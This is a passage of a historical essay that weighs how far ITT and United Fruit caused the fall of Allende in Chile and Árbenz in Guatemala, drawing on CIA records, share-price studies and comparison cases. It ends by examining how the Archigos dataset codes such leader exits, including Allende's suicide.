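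Two attempts to kidnap Schneider, on 19 and 20 October, failed. On 22 October Viaux's men tried again, Schneider resisted, and they shot him fatally. The Church Committee concluded that his killers were apparently not the people who had received the CIA's guns, which the plotters returned. The National Security Archive nevertheless counts the killing as part of the CIA's covert action. The agency did not order the attack, but it had encouraged several groups to attempt a coup that it knew would begin with Schneider's abduction. It therefore bears some responsibility for his death, even if the men it armed did not kill him.

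The killing ended the plotting. Congress elected Allende by 153 votes to 35 on 24 October, and he took office on 3 November.

ITT does not appear to have helped run Track II, but some of its executives knew something was going on. On 9 October William Merriam, head of its Washington office, wrote to McCone that people were still approaching selected officers to lead an uprising, without success so far. Archivo Chile holds the letter in Spanish translation. Harold Hendrix, who handled ITT's public relations in Latin America, had also reported a "green light" for American action against Allende. He told the Senate in 1973 that this came from a Chilean close to Frei. Few of the senators believed him, according to the CIA's internal review of the testimony, *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973* (1973). Senator Charles Percy thought the information was too detailed to have come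 from such a source. A leak from an American official seems at least as likely, but that would show only that ITT knew about the plot, not that it supported it.

### The CIA asks for economic disorder

After turning down ITT's money, the CIA asked the company for help. On 29 September the 40 Committee agreed that the Chilean military would probably not act without economic pressure, and decided to ask American companies to help apply it. The same day, Broe met Edward Gerrity, a senior vice-president of ITT, and proposed a plan to speed up economic disorder in Chile. ITT rejected the plan.

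McCone played this down when he testified. He said that Broe had been "exploring" and that the CIA's staff had a "shopping list" of ideas that Helms had never approved. But according to the Church Committee's chronology, Broe held the meeting on Helms's instructions, which McCone may not have known.

ITT had practical reasons to refuse. It had a telephone network in Santiago and would suffer if Chile collapsed, and it could not cause a collapse alone. In his letter of 9 October, Merriam reported almost no progress in getting other American companies to cooperate. General Motors and Ford, for example, said they had too much inventory to take risks. ITT seems to have preferred publicity. A company memorandum initialed HH, presumably by Hendrix, recommended pressing the US government's information service to circulate El Mercurio's editorials in Latin America and Europe.

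Sources disagree over whether anyone tried to cause an economic crisis in Chile in 1970. An article in the collection *Chile: The Balanced View* finds no substantial evidence of an attempt in ITT's papers or the 1973 hearings, although it accepts that people discussed one. The Church Committee, which had better records, found that the 40 Committee had approved cutting off credit and pressing companies to reduce their investment, and that a financial panic followed. The panic did not stop the vote in Congress, and it is hard to say how much of it came from withheld credit, because many Chileans feared an Allende government anyway and CIA propaganda had encouraged that fear.

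### ITT's plans of 1971

Allende began with copper and left the telephone company alone for most of his first year. In July 1971 the Chilean Congress, including his opponents, voted unanimously to allow the nationalisation of the copper industry and its American-owned mines. In September Allende announced that he would deduct "excess profits" from the compensation. According to *Chile: The Balanced View*, the deduction exceeded the official value of Anaconda's and Kennecott's mines, which left both companies with nothing at that stage. On 29 September the government took over management of the telephone company, although ITT kept its shares.

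ITT then sent the White House an 18-point plan to make sure Allende would not "get through the crucial next six months". The White House rejected it. The Church Committee's chronology seems to list this plan under October 1970, but October 1971 is much more likely, because the wording suits a president already in office and ITT had just lost control of its company in Chile.

This plan is the clearest evidence that ITT backed a removal. In 1970 the company had tried to influence who would become president, but now it was asking the US government to help bring down a sitting president. Its offer of help failed, but trying to persuade a government to remove a leader still counts as backing a removal.

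The company also joined other American investors in a meeting with the State Department that autumn. There it submitted what it called a Chile White Paper, with seven proposals for economic pressure. *Chile: The Balanced View* lists several of them. The table compares some of the proposals with American policy during Allende's presidency, as the Church Committee described it.

| ITT's proposal | What the US government and lenders did |
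|---|---|
| Stop American aid that was already on its way | Kept paying out under earlier agreements |
| Veto loans from the Inter-American Development Bank | Kept new proposals under study so that they never came to a vote, apart from two small university loans in January 1971 |
| Block World Bank loans | The World Bank made no new loans to Chile from 1970 to 1973 |
| Advise banks to refuse further credit | Short-term American commercial credit fell from about $300 million to about $30 million, for both political and economic reasons |

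Nixon's government adopted its policy of economic pressure in November 1970, almost a year before the White Paper, so the table does not show that Washington was following ITT's wishes. ITT wanted a harsher version of that policy and did not get it on aid already in the pipeline. In a memorandum on the meeting, quoted in *Chile: The Balanced View*, ITT complained that the Secretary of State, William Rogers, was going along with a "soft-line low profile policy". The article therefore calls "invisible blockade", a phrase Allende's supporters used, an exaggeration for late 1971.

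The pressure still hurt Chile, which earned about four-fifths of its foreign currency from copper and depended on American spare parts. By late 1972 its economy ministry estimated that nearly a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine could not run because they lacked parts or tyres. But Chile obtained some $600 million in other credits and loans that year, and Allende's own spending policies contributed to the crisis. The Church Committee declined to say whether foreign or domestic causes mattered more.

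### Paying for the opposition

Nixon's National Security Council met a few days after Allende's inauguration. "We can bring his downfall, perhaps," one participant said, according to the National Security Archive (2020). The U.S. government publicly promised correct relations while the 40 Committee secretly approved more than $7 million over the next three years for Allende's opponents and for propaganda.

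Political parties received more than half of the approved money, and most of their share went to the Christian Democrats. The money paid for election campaigns and for newspapers and radio stations that attacked the government between elections. El Mercurio got about $1.5 million from the CIA. The agency justified this with reports that Allende was trying to close the paper, although an American intelligence estimate of August 1971 had found that it was keeping its independence. In September 1971 the 40 Committee approved $700,000 for the paper.

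ITT helped the same newspaper group. The Church Committee found that both the company and the US government were paying people connected with El Mercurio, and that the funding continued after Allende took office. CIA records cited by the National Security Archive show that ITT sent the Edwards group money in instalments of $100,000 through a Swiss bank account, though the total is unclear. These payments matter more for 1973 than ITT's better-known offer of $1 million, because ITT actually made them and the recipient later worked to bring about a coup.

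In May 1973 the CIA's office in Santiago named the El Mercurio chain among the most militant parts of the opposition. It reported that these groups wanted to create a conflict that would lead to military intervention, and that each was trying to coordinate with military officers it knew. After the coup, CIA officers wrote that their propaganda project had played "a significant role in setting the stage" for it. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they were asking for more money for the project.

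The 40 Committee never approved money for the striking truck owners during the strikes that paralysed the country in 1972 and 1973. But in November 1972 the CIA learned that a business group it funded had passed them $2,800. It rebuked the group but gave it more money the following month. The strikers could not have held out for so long on their unions' funds alone, and nobody has established how much American money reached them through the parties and business groups.

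### The coup of 11 September 1973

In the March 1973 elections, the opposition hoped to win two-thirds of the Senate seats, which might have let it impeach Allende. It won 54.7% of the vote but fell short of its target, and Allende's coalition gained seats in both houses. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive uses declassified records to trace what American officials did next (Kornbluh, 2023, in *Chile's Coup at 50*).

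On 14 March, CIA officers in Santiago proposed trying to persuade as much of the military as possible to overthrow the government. On 1 May, CIA superiors told their chief, Raymond Warren, who sent the 1978 memorandum, to wait until there was better evidence that the military would attempt a coup and that the opposition parties would support it. State Department officials preferred to help the opposition win the 1976 election. In April, however, the CIA had approved closer contact with military officers, partly so it could influence key commanders if the military decided to act.

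Chilean officers were already plotting. On 29 June several army units attacked the presidential palace, but the heads of the armed forces stayed loyal. General Carlos Prats, Schneider's successor, was the main obstacle until he resigned in late August, after El Mercurio and the right had campaigned against him. General Augusto Pinochet, who took over the army, joined the plot late because the plotters had earlier considered him unsuitable to replace Prats.

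A team of three representatives from each service and selected right-wing civilians drew up the final plan for the coup. The team presented it to the heads of the army, navy and air force at meetings on 1 and 2 September. They approved it and set the coup for 10 September, but later postponed it to 11 September.

Throughout July, August and September, the CIA received reports on the group that carried out the coup. On 8 September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency warned Washington that a coup was imminent, and on 10 September the CIA reported the correct date and the time of the first radio announcement. That night an officer in the plot asked an American official whether the United States would help if the coup went badly. The official promised to pass the question on. The State Department had already discussed wanting some "capability for influencing the situation" if a coup that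 suited it looked likely to fail.

The plotters did not need the help. The navy took the port of Valparaíso early in the morning, and the air force fired rockets at the palace around noon. Soldiers found Allende dead in his office at about two o'clock. He had shot himself, which makes it hard to record simply how he left office.

Kornbluh does not think the CIA had a direct role in the military action, if "direct" means planning, equipment, strategic support or guarantees. His view carries some weight because he is a severe critic of American policy. The Church Committee also found no evidence of direct involvement. Jack Devine, a CIA officer in Santiago at the time, denies that the agency plotted with the military in 1973, though he is hardly a neutral witness. On 16 September Kissinger told Nixon, "We didn't do it. I mean we helped them." In the National Security Archive's version of the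 conversation, he then said that somebody had created the best possible conditions, but a word is missing from the passage.

Some senior CIA officers thought the agency's actions in 1970 contributed to the 1973 coup. Thomas Karamessines, who had overseen the agency's covert operations, testified that Track II, its 1970 effort to promote a coup, "never really ended" and had an effect in 1973. Chilean officers who knew that the United States had once sought a coup could reasonably expect it to welcome another. This plausibly explains why they felt safe from American punishment, but they also had their own reasons to act and planned the coup themselves.

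The written record has gaps. Nixon and Kissinger made many decisions on Chile in private meetings and telephone calls, according to the State Department's historians, and the White House taping system was not running in September 1970 or September 1973. But documents have kept appearing. In August 2023, the CIA released the intelligence brief it had prepared for Nixon on the day of the coup, according to the National Security Archive's *Chile Project Postings*.

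### Does anything tie ITT to the coup?

Nobody has produced evidence that ITT planned the 1973 coup, paid the officers who carried it out or knew when it would happen. Kornbluh's account of the months before the coup mentions the company only as the subject of a Senate investigation. According to Warren's memorandum, the CIA and ITT were occasionally in contact after Allende's inauguration and exchanged information, but had no joint programme of action. The CIA was defending itself in the memorandum, but nothing in the Church Committee's findings contradicts it.

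The case against ITT therefore rests mainly on its payments to the Edwards group. If some of that money helped El Mercurio survive, and the newspaper helped persuade officers to act, then ITT contributed something to the overthrow. Both are possible, but the CIA also gave the paper a large sum, and it is unclear how much ITT's share mattered. ITT's 1971 plans show what the company wanted, which makes it harder to believe the money had an innocent purpose.

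The absence of further evidence is not very reassuring, because investigators looked mostly at earlier years. The leaked company papers that started the scandal dealt with 1970 and 1971, as did *The International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71* (1973), a report that the Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations finished in June 1973, almost three months before the coup. Still, ITT had lost control of its telephone company by then and was under close scrutiny in Washington, so it was poorly placed to help with a new plot.

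ITT's earlier efforts to get American help against Allende may even have made the US government more cautious. Kornbluh reports that senior CIA officials resisted the Santiago office's proposals in 1973 partly because senators were investigating ITT and covert operations in Chile. The officials feared exposure if they worked directly with the plotters.

### Leaks, hearings and an insurance claim

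The scandal began in March 1972, when the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson published extracts from ITT's internal memos. On 12 May Allende asked the Chilean Congress for a constitutional amendment to expropriate ITT's share of the telephone company. He had other reasons to want this, and he and ITT were far apart on the price, but the leak must have made it harder for anyone in Chile to defend ITT.

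The Monroe News-Star reported that an unnamed senator had accepted, for the time being, the CIA's explanation that it and ITT had only exchanged information before the election. The Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations held public hearings from 20 March to 2 April 1973 and questioned Broe, although the CIA negotiated over which parts of his testimony the subcommittee could publish (CIA, 1973). The CIA's own reviewer thought Merriam and Gerrity were the most evasive of ITT's witnesses.

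The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* quotes Geneen, who testified last, as saying, "ITT did not take any steps to block the election of Salvador Allende." He added that ITT had not contributed money to any government for that purpose. The second statement was true only because the CIA had declined the money. The first cannot be reconciled with the $350,000 that the Church Committee later traced to Alessandri's side. The committee also noted that, because the CIA cooperated with companies, it might know that an executive's testimony was false but be unable to say so without revealing its own secrets.

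Later in 1973, senators prepared a bill to make such alliances between companies and government agencies a crime, punishable by fines and prison sentences (*US and ITT in Chile*, a press clipping in the CIA's files). Congress instead passed a law in 1974 that required the president to find that a covert operation was necessary for national security, and required the CIA's director to notify six committees of Congress. The law did not make it a crime for a company to offer the CIA money.

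After the expropriation, ITT also claimed about $92.5 million from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a US federal agency that had insured its Chilean investment. The agency refused to pay in April 1973, but arbitrators ruled for ITT in November 1974. Multinational Monitor's *ITT Spying on the Home Front* (1980) reports that the company monitored Allende's sympathisers in Chile solidarity groups in the United States throughout 1974 and 1975, and that a source photographed attendees at one conference.

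The criminal cases achieved little. In 1977 Helms pleaded no contest to charges of failing to testify fully to the Senate about Chile, and received a fine and a suspended sentence. In 1978 the Justice Department charged Gerrity and Robert Berrellez, another ITT public relations man, with perjury over their 1973 testimony. It never charged Geneen, and it dropped both perjury cases the next year because trials might have exposed classified information.

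## Did the companies cause the removals?

Even if the Justice Department had gone ahead with its perjury cases over Chile, the verdicts would have settled only whether two ITT employees lied to the Senate, not whether ITT helped cause Allende's fall. People who say that a company "caused" a removal can mean at least three things.

People who say a company caused a leader's removal may mean that the company ended up better off than if the leader had stayed, that it did something that made the removal more likely, or that the leader would have stayed in office without the company. This last and strongest claim needs a time limit, because every leader leaves eventually. The end of the leader's term seems fair. Árbenz's term was due to end in 1957 and Allende's in 1976.

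Share prices can show that a company benefited from a leader's removal. To show that the company contributed, a historian needs evidence that it did something that affected the actions of the people who removed the leader. Showing that the leader would not have been removed without the company also requires judging what everyone else would have done in its absence.

If the company worked through its home government, that judgement depends on how likely the government was to leave the leader alone if the company had kept quiet, and how likely he was then to finish his term. If those chances were, to invent some numbers, 30% and 60%, he would have had an 18% chance of surviving without the company's involvement. Someone can therefore believe that a company had a lot of influence in Washington and still think that its target would probably have fallen anyway. The East India Company had its own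 army and did not need to persuade London, so the main doubt about Plassey is how much the nawab's officers could have done alone.

### The argument about United Fruit

The claim that United Fruit made the difference in Guatemala rests on four premises:

1. Árbenz's reforms hurt the company, and it wanted him gone.
2. The company convinced American officials that he was a Communist threat.
3. The US government would have left him alone if the company had not done this.
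4. Árbenz would have finished his term if the US government had left him alone.

Hardly anyone disputes that United Fruit wanted Árbenz gone. The best-known case that it got the US government to remove him is *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer. According to Stephen Streeter's survey of the debate, published by History Cooperative, they called the company's role "decisive", arguing that Eisenhower's government would probably have ignored Guatemala if the company had not exaggerated the Communist threat. They also alleged that Allen Dulles promised a senior company official that any government that replaced Árbenz would protect the company's interests. Streeter thinks they relied on selective and circumstantial evidence.

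Streeter sorts writers on the coup into three schools. Realists, including several American scholars of the 1950s, saw Árbenz as a Soviet puppet and his removal as necessary. Revisionists, who became more influential in the 1960s and 1970s, blamed American economic expansion, and *Bitter Fruit* marked the height of their popularity. Postrevisionists agree that Moscow was not behind events in Guatemala, but they put more weight on officials' mistaken beliefs than on pressure from the company. Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala*, the first account based on archives, argued in 1982 that officials had mistaken a middle-class reformer for a Communist.

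The company did try to influence those beliefs. Bernays and Corcoran later bragged that they had promoted stories about Communism in Guatemala to get the US government to remove Árbenz. But both men sold influence for a living, so they had good reason to exaggerate theirs.

Corcoran's first efforts in Washington won little support. According to Cullather's CIA history (in Cullather and Gleijeses), Corcoran met Thomas Mann, the State Department official in charge of Central America, in May 1950 and asked how to get a centrist elected in Guatemala. Mann saw no need for special action. Corcoran also went to Allen Dulles, but the CIA showed little interest without the State Department's approval. Three months later, officials in the CIA's covert-action office started worrying about Guatemala themselves. They approved a $6,000 project, with an agent who was to enrol at an anthropology institute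 in Guatemala City. Cullather attributes the growing alarm to events unrelated to the banana trade: the Berlin crisis, the Communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic bomb.

### How real was the Communist threat?

The historians' most important disagreement is about whether Árbenz had a real connection to Communism. If he had none, somebody must have misled the American officials, and United Fruit is an obvious suspect. Piero Gleijeses undermined this argument in *Shattered Hope* (1991), for which he interviewed Árbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan Communists. According to Streeter's summary, Gleijeses found that Árbenz never formally joined the party but enacted the land reform because he sympathised with its ideas. The party hoped that the local committees carrying out the reform would radicalise the peasants, and American intelligence warned of this.

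Officials were still wrong about Moscow, which did not control the Guatemalan party and was not interested in helping it. Cullather mentions only one Soviet approach to Árbenz's government, an attempt to buy bananas that failed because the Guatemalans could not arrange transport without United Fruit. But officials could see real Communists close to the president, which would have worried them without any prompting from a public relations firm. José Manuel Fortuny, the party's former leader, told Gleijeses, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

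Immerman's version allows for more influence by the company, since officials who confuse nationalism with Communism are easier to mislead. But the CIA's view of Decree 900, the Guatemalan land reform, is hard to explain as a defence of large landowners. Cullather found that the agency was running its own programme to encourage small farms abroad. In one country, whose name the censors removed, the programme organised 15,000 peasants into 75 study groups, each with a credit union to help members buy land. The CIA objected to the Guatemalan reform mainly because Communists would get the credit for it.

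The antitrust suit against United Fruit in July 1954 also suggests that the government had its own reasons for acting. Justice Department lawyers were preparing the case in 1951 when the State Department argued that weakening the company would damage American foreign policy. The government suspended the case until the situation in Guatemala improved. Cullather concludes that Truman's officials wanted to use the company against Communism, rather than the other way round. Still, the delay gave United Fruit three more years before the suit.

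Cullather's evidence has limits. He warns that CIA officers often knew or cared little about the motives of the State Department and White House officials who made the final decision. To finish within a year, he also set aside the operation's financial and radio records, about a third of the total. If the company made payments that nobody has found yet, those records could show them.

Other testimony that the company mattered little comes from people who would have denied its influence whether or not it was real. Ten days before the invasion, John Foster Dulles told reporters that "if they gave a gold piece for every banana, the problem would remain", but he was unlikely to tell them that the United States was about to overthrow a government for a fruit company.

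Streeter asks why, if the company was so important, the declassified American records contain so little evidence of its influence. This argument was stronger when he wrote, around 2000, than it is now, because the documents the State Department published in 2003 include the CIA summary that traces PBFORTUNE to a request from Corcoran, the company's lobbyist. The summary shows that Corcoran could get a hearing from the head of the CIA. But it mostly concerns PBFORTUNE, which the State Department cancelled, so it does not show that Eisenhower needed persuading a year later.

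### Would Árbenz have fallen anyway?

Even without the CIA, Árbenz might not have finished his term. The historian Jim Handy found that many officers disliked the land reform, and plotting against Árbenz had begun by early 1954. Streeter thinks Árbenz would likely have fallen even without American intervention, although he also says that Castillo Armas could not have won without it. Both can be true, because another officer could have led a coup. But plots in Latin American armies often came to nothing, and Árbenz had survived earlier ones, so Handy's evidence makes it uncertain, but not unlikely, that Árbenz would have stayed in office.

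The coup would therefore probably have happened without United Fruit. The evidence that the company contributed is much stronger. PBFORTUNE gave the CIA a leader, a force in exile and a stock of weapons. The agency kept paying the leader, Castillo Armas, $3,000 a week after the State Department cancelled the plan, so the planners of PBSUCCESS did not have to start from nothing.

The company may also have contributed in ways it did not intend. Cullather argues that resistance from United Fruit and Washington pushed Árbenz towards a more radical programme and towards friends who supported it. He also blames American commercial interests, particularly United Fruit, for a revolt at Salamá on 29 March 1953. About 200 raiders from nearby banana plantations held the town for 17 hours before the revolt failed. The government then crushed the opposition, and the CIA lost all its contacts inside the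 country. With no organised opposition left to moderate Árbenz, American officials had fewer alternatives to an invasion by exiles.

### Applying the test to ITT

ITT had less at stake in Chile, relative to its size, than the copper companies. Dube and colleagues put the expropriated assets at about 4% of ITT's market value, compared with two-thirds for Anaconda. ITT could reasonably expect a better settlement from whoever replaced Allende, so it probably benefited from the coup but did not need it to survive.

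The best evidence that ITT contributed is still its payments to El Mercurio's owners, although the CIA could probably have replaced them.

ITT did not make the difference in Chile. Nixon's government acted against Allende without ITT's money or its 18-point plan, and Chilean officers planned the coup themselves. Dube and colleagues repeat the common statement that ITT offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Allende's government, but ITT made the offer before Allende took office.

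### What the share prices show

The economists Dube, Kaplan and Naidu measured what investors thought a coup was worth to the companies. They started with a list of CIA operations and kept those in which the CIA had tried to change the regime, the planning documents were public, and the government had expropriated property from a publicly traded company. This left Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. They excluded Indonesia because its planning documents were still secret.

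The sample has 18 companies, of which 11 had lost property in Cuba and six in Chile. ITT and United Fruit each appear in two countries. Dube and colleagues calculated each company's exposure, which is the value of its expropriated assets divided by its market value before the nationalising government took power. The Congo fits less well than the other cases because Lumumba had not taken Union Minière's property, so they used the taxes that the company avoided paying to his government.

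The economists then identified 22 secret events. Most were either decisions by a head of government or an intelligence chief to go ahead with an operation, or grants of at least $1 million to pay for one. Five were decisions to cancel or scale back an operation, which should have pushed share prices down.

An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that its usual relationship with the rest of the market does not explain. In slightly simplified form, the study's equation is:

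*return = usual response to the market + γ × exposure + random error*

The exposure term applies only in the period of days that starts with a secret event. The usual response is the response to the market as a whole and to three common differences in returns, which are those between small and large companies, between cheap and expensive shares, and between shares that have recently done well and those that have done badly. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the average daily abnormal return for a company that had lost everything to expropriation. Multiplying γ by the number of days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

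Suppose a company's shares normally rise 0.8% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% in the four days after a secret authorisation and the shares rise 2.2%, the abnormal return is 2.2% minus 0.8%, or 1.4%. If the host government had taken assets worth 15% of the company, the equivalent return for a fully nationalised company would be about 9.3% (1.4% divided by 0.15).

The study's actual average was 9.4%. The table gives its main results for a fully nationalised company. An asterisk marks figures that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

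| Country | 4 days from a secret event | 16 days from a secret event | First day after the coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 9.4%* | 13.4%* | 10.0%* |
| Iran | 7.4%* | 20.2%* | 7.0% |
| Guatemala | 16.5%* | 18.6% | 22.7%* |
| Congo | 22.7% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Cuba | −1.4% | 1.5% | −5.5%* |
| Chile | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.1%* |

The Cuban figure in the last column follows a failed invasion, and the Chilean and Congolese figures are for the day of each coup. Real companies gained much less than the table suggests, because none had lost everything. United Fruit's exposure in Guatemala was just under 15%, so its shares rose about 2.4% over four days. At the market value used in the study, that was about $13 million for each authorisation.

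### Leaks before the coups

Most of the rise in the companies' share prices came before the coups. For Guatemala, the study counts three secret authorisations and one cancellation as a net two authorisations. Each added about 20% over 13 days, which compounds to 44%. The first day of the new government added 23%, so the secret decisions account for 44 of the 67 points, or about two-thirds. Across the four successful coups, the secret decisions added roughly three times as much as the coups themselves.

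The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Returns were above the usual median in 18 of the 22 events, which would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates by five to forty days, or substituted similar companies that had lost nothing. After decisions to cancel or scale back a coup, the shares of a fully nationalised company fell 11.7% within four days.

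Cuba may be the exception because little about the plan was still secret. The press covered the preparations for the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of April 1961, so widely that President John Kennedy complained that Fidel Castro did not need spies, only newspapers. Investors may also have doubted that the plan would work, but some must have thought it might, because the companies' shares fell when it failed.

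The results for single countries are less reliable than the average. Three of the four Chilean events are grants by the 40 Committee, which spent most of its money on political parties and the press. A trader who heard about such a grant would not have learned that a coup was coming, which may be why Chile shows so little effect. For Guatemala, the study dates the approval of PBFORTUNE to 18 August 1952, but Cullather writes that Bedell Smith signed the order on 9 September. With only four events, one wrong date could change the result substantially. The 13-day figure for Guatemala is also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

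Even if the figures are all right, they don't show that the companies were responsible for the coups. A company's shares can rise on leaked news of an event it did nothing to cause. The leaks went from the government to the market, so they are not evidence of what the companies had earlier said to the government. The companies' shares showed no unusual trend in the 20 days before the decisions, so the CIA was apparently not reacting to sudden falls in their value, but the companies could still have been lobbying for years.

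Dube and colleagues conclude that companies had a strong incentive to lobby for coups, but do not claim that lobbying was decisive. They overstate when they say that successful coups always restored corporate property, because Chile's military government kept the large copper mines and compensated their former owners.

Another reason the study cannot settle the question of cause is that it includes only countries where the CIA tried to change the regime. If companies' complaints produced coups, expropriations that angered companies should have led to coups more often than other disputes did. Testing that requires looking at expropriations that were not followed by a coup.

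### Expropriations without a coup

In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico expropriated the American and British oil companies. The companies organised a boycott and pressed the US government to take a hard line. Franklin Roosevelt's government accepted Mexico's right to take the property but asked for compensation, and the two governments settled in the early 1940s for far less than the companies wanted. With a world war approaching, Roosevelt put good relations with Mexico ahead of the companies' demands. The CIA did not exist yet, but the United States could have sent troops, as it had twice in the 1910s.

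Peru is a better comparison with Chile. In October 1968 a new military government under General Juan Velasco seized the property of the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey. Nixon, who took office three months later, restricted Peru's access to credit but avoided a formal cut-off of aid, and his government negotiated a settlement in 1974. During the same years, it worked to bring down Allende, who was a Marxist with Communists in his coalition, while Velasco was a nationalist officer. The Peruvian army was also already in power, so the CIA would have had trouble finding anyone to stage a coup.

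Bolivia offers a comparison with Guatemala. In 1952 its revolutionary government nationalised the three largest tin companies, one of which had many American shareholders. Eisenhower's government gave Bolivia aid because it thought the country's leaders could keep the Communists out.

These cases make it hard to argue that expropriation was enough to bring about a coup. Nationalisations peaked in the early 1970s, yet Chile is the only country on Dube and colleagues' list of operations where the CIA planned a coup in that decade. But it can be hard to tell which coups had no American involvement. Dube and colleagues classed Brazil and Indonesia as having none, as far as they knew. Yet according to American records, the United States prepared in 1964 to send fuel, arms and warships to support Brazil's military plotters, who won before they needed them.

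### Security motives and who defined them

The political scientist Stephen Krasner compared many such disputes in *Defending the National Interest* (1978), a study of American policy towards investments in raw materials. He found that officials often helped companies with diplomacy and economic pressure, but used force or covert action only when they thought a country might turn Communist. The government usually put its broader aims ahead of a company's interests when the two conflicted. The Guatemalan case, including the antitrust suit against United Fruit, fits this pattern well.

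Lindsey O'Rourke reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases in *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, and argued that security was the main motive. Many of the targets were in the Soviet bloc, where American companies had little to gain. Similarly, in the list that Dube and colleagues used, two of the eight countries where the CIA planned a coup, Albania and Tibet, had not expropriated any multinational's property.

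One objection is that security and business are not separate motives. An official who believes that American safety depends on open markets and friendly investors will protect companies without being lobbied. Krasner's evidence that the government sometimes overruled individual companies does not refute this, because such an official could sacrifice one company to protect investment in general. The historian Stephen Rabe, whom Streeter quotes, suggests that to rank strategic and economic motives in Guatemala may be "to draw distinctions without differences". Albania and Tibet are harder to explain this way, though one could argue that containing Communism in any country helped protect investment in others.

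A narrower objection is that companies shaped what officials saw as a threat. United Fruit's public relations director told audiences that when Communists attacked "United Fruit", they really meant the United States. If officials came to believe this, their files would record a fear of Communism and hardly mention the company, which is what historians found. In that case, the lack of evidence for the company's influence would be a sign that its persuasion had worked.

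This is possible, but a claim is hard to test when missing evidence is treated as support for it. The cases without a coup provide a partial check. The oil companies also ran a publicity campaign against Mexico, but Roosevelt still negotiated. In Guatemala, Corcoran made no progress in 1950, when the State Department still expected Árbenz to be a moderate, and did much better in 1952, when the CIA was already alarmed. Corporate persuasion seems to have worked mainly on officials who were already afraid. If so, it contributed to their decisions but was not the cause of them.

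## How data on leader exits record these removals

Historians can argue about United Fruit's influence because they have hundreds of documents on a single coup. Political scientists who compare thousands of leaders reduce each loss of office to one or two codes, and Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, has no code for a company that helps remove one.

### The Archigos rule

In the *Archigos* dataset, Goemans and colleagues identify who actually held power in each independent state from 1875 onwards and record how that person gained and lost office. Version 4.1 runs to the end of 2015 and comes with almost 900 pages of case descriptions, according to Goemans's *Archigos* web page. The copy in peacesciencer, a package for the statistics language R, has 3,409 entries.

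Archigos has categories for regular exits, irregular exits, foreign removals and natural deaths. It counts an exit as a foreign removal only if another state intervenes directly, "as in the case of a successful invasion". Goemans and colleagues count a coup by domestic forces as an irregular exit even where another country "is perceived or known to have orchestrated" it. Their two examples are Allende in Chile and Mossadegh in Iran.

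Because of the words "perceived or known", naming Allende does not imply that the United States organised the 1973 coup, and coders can fill in the column without settling that question.

They treat a new leader's arrival in much the same way. A leader counts as foreign-imposed only if another state put him or her in office directly; foreign support or indirect influence is not enough. Castillo Armas, whom the CIA had armed and paid, negotiated his way into a junta with Guatemalan officers, so he probably does not qualify.

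The coders are less cautious when they decide who is in charge. They look past formal titles, so Rafael Trujillo counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 even though somebody else was president. When soldiers carry out a coup, the coders do not look for who was behind them. The difference is defensible, because a man who runs a country from behind the scenes does so for years and many people see him do it, while a foreign government's part in a coup may consist of a few secret conversations.

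### The finer exit codes

For leaders who lost office after 1918, Goemans and colleagues also divide irregular exits into ten types. Six of these form three pairs, each separating removals by domestic actors with foreign support from those without it.

| Who removed the leader | With foreign support | Without foreign support |
|---|---|---|
| Popular protesters | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Domestic rebel forces | Type 3 | Type 4 |
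| Domestic military actors | Type 5 | Type 6 |

Type 7 is the threat or use of foreign force, and type 8 is assassination by an individual without support. Type 9 covers power struggles within the military that leave an institution such as a junta in place. Type 10 covers everything else. In the 2009 description of the data, type 10 included 13 leaders, eight removed by domestic actors and five by foreign actors.

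Anyone looking for covert action should therefore start with types 1, 3 and 5. A study that counted only foreign removals would miss nearly all covert action. Most of the American attempts on O'Rourke's Cold War list were covert, and under the Archigos rule mainly the open ones could lead to an exit coded as a foreign removal.

None of the ten types mentions a company, but "foreign support" might sometimes cover a company's help, because the list does not specify that the support has to come from a state. If a researcher coding a case knew that United Fruit had given a rebel leader money, "with foreign support" would be a reasonable choice. This makes no difference for Guatemala, where the CIA's help would justify the same code, but it would matter if a company backed a revolt without its home government's help.

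A domestic company's help would not show up in the Archigos code at all, because it is not foreign. Agustín Edwards, the newspaper owner who discussed a Chilean coup in Washington in 1970, was himself Chilean. Whether a payment to the plotters changed the code could therefore depend on whether it came from ITT in New York or a bank in Santiago.

Zemurray's expedition to Honduras would have been the most interesting test of the pairs, because he acted against American policy. But President Dávila left office in 1911, before the finer codes begin. As of 2009, 148 irregular exits from before 1919 still lacked these codes.

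### Allende's suicide

Chile is also hard to code because of how Allende died. Goemans and colleagues count suicide, like illness, as natural death. Allende shot himself in the presidential palace during the coup, without having resigned. A coder who applied the suicide rule literally would record his exit as a natural death.

The researchers evidently did not do this, since they name him as an example of an irregular exit. The obvious justification is that the armed forces had already taken the country from him, and he would have lost office that afternoon whether he lived or died. Their choice makes sense, but it requires a judgement about what ended his time in office, and the rule on foreign removal was meant to avoid such judgements.

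The ten finer types apply only to irregular exits. If Allende's exit had been coded as a natural death, the data would not record whether it had foreign support, and any study based on irregular exits would omit one of the best-known coups of the century. Archigos also records what happened to leaders in the year after they lost office, but leaves this blank for those who died in office. Whether Allende belongs in that group or among the leaders who were harmed after a coup depends on when he stopped being president.

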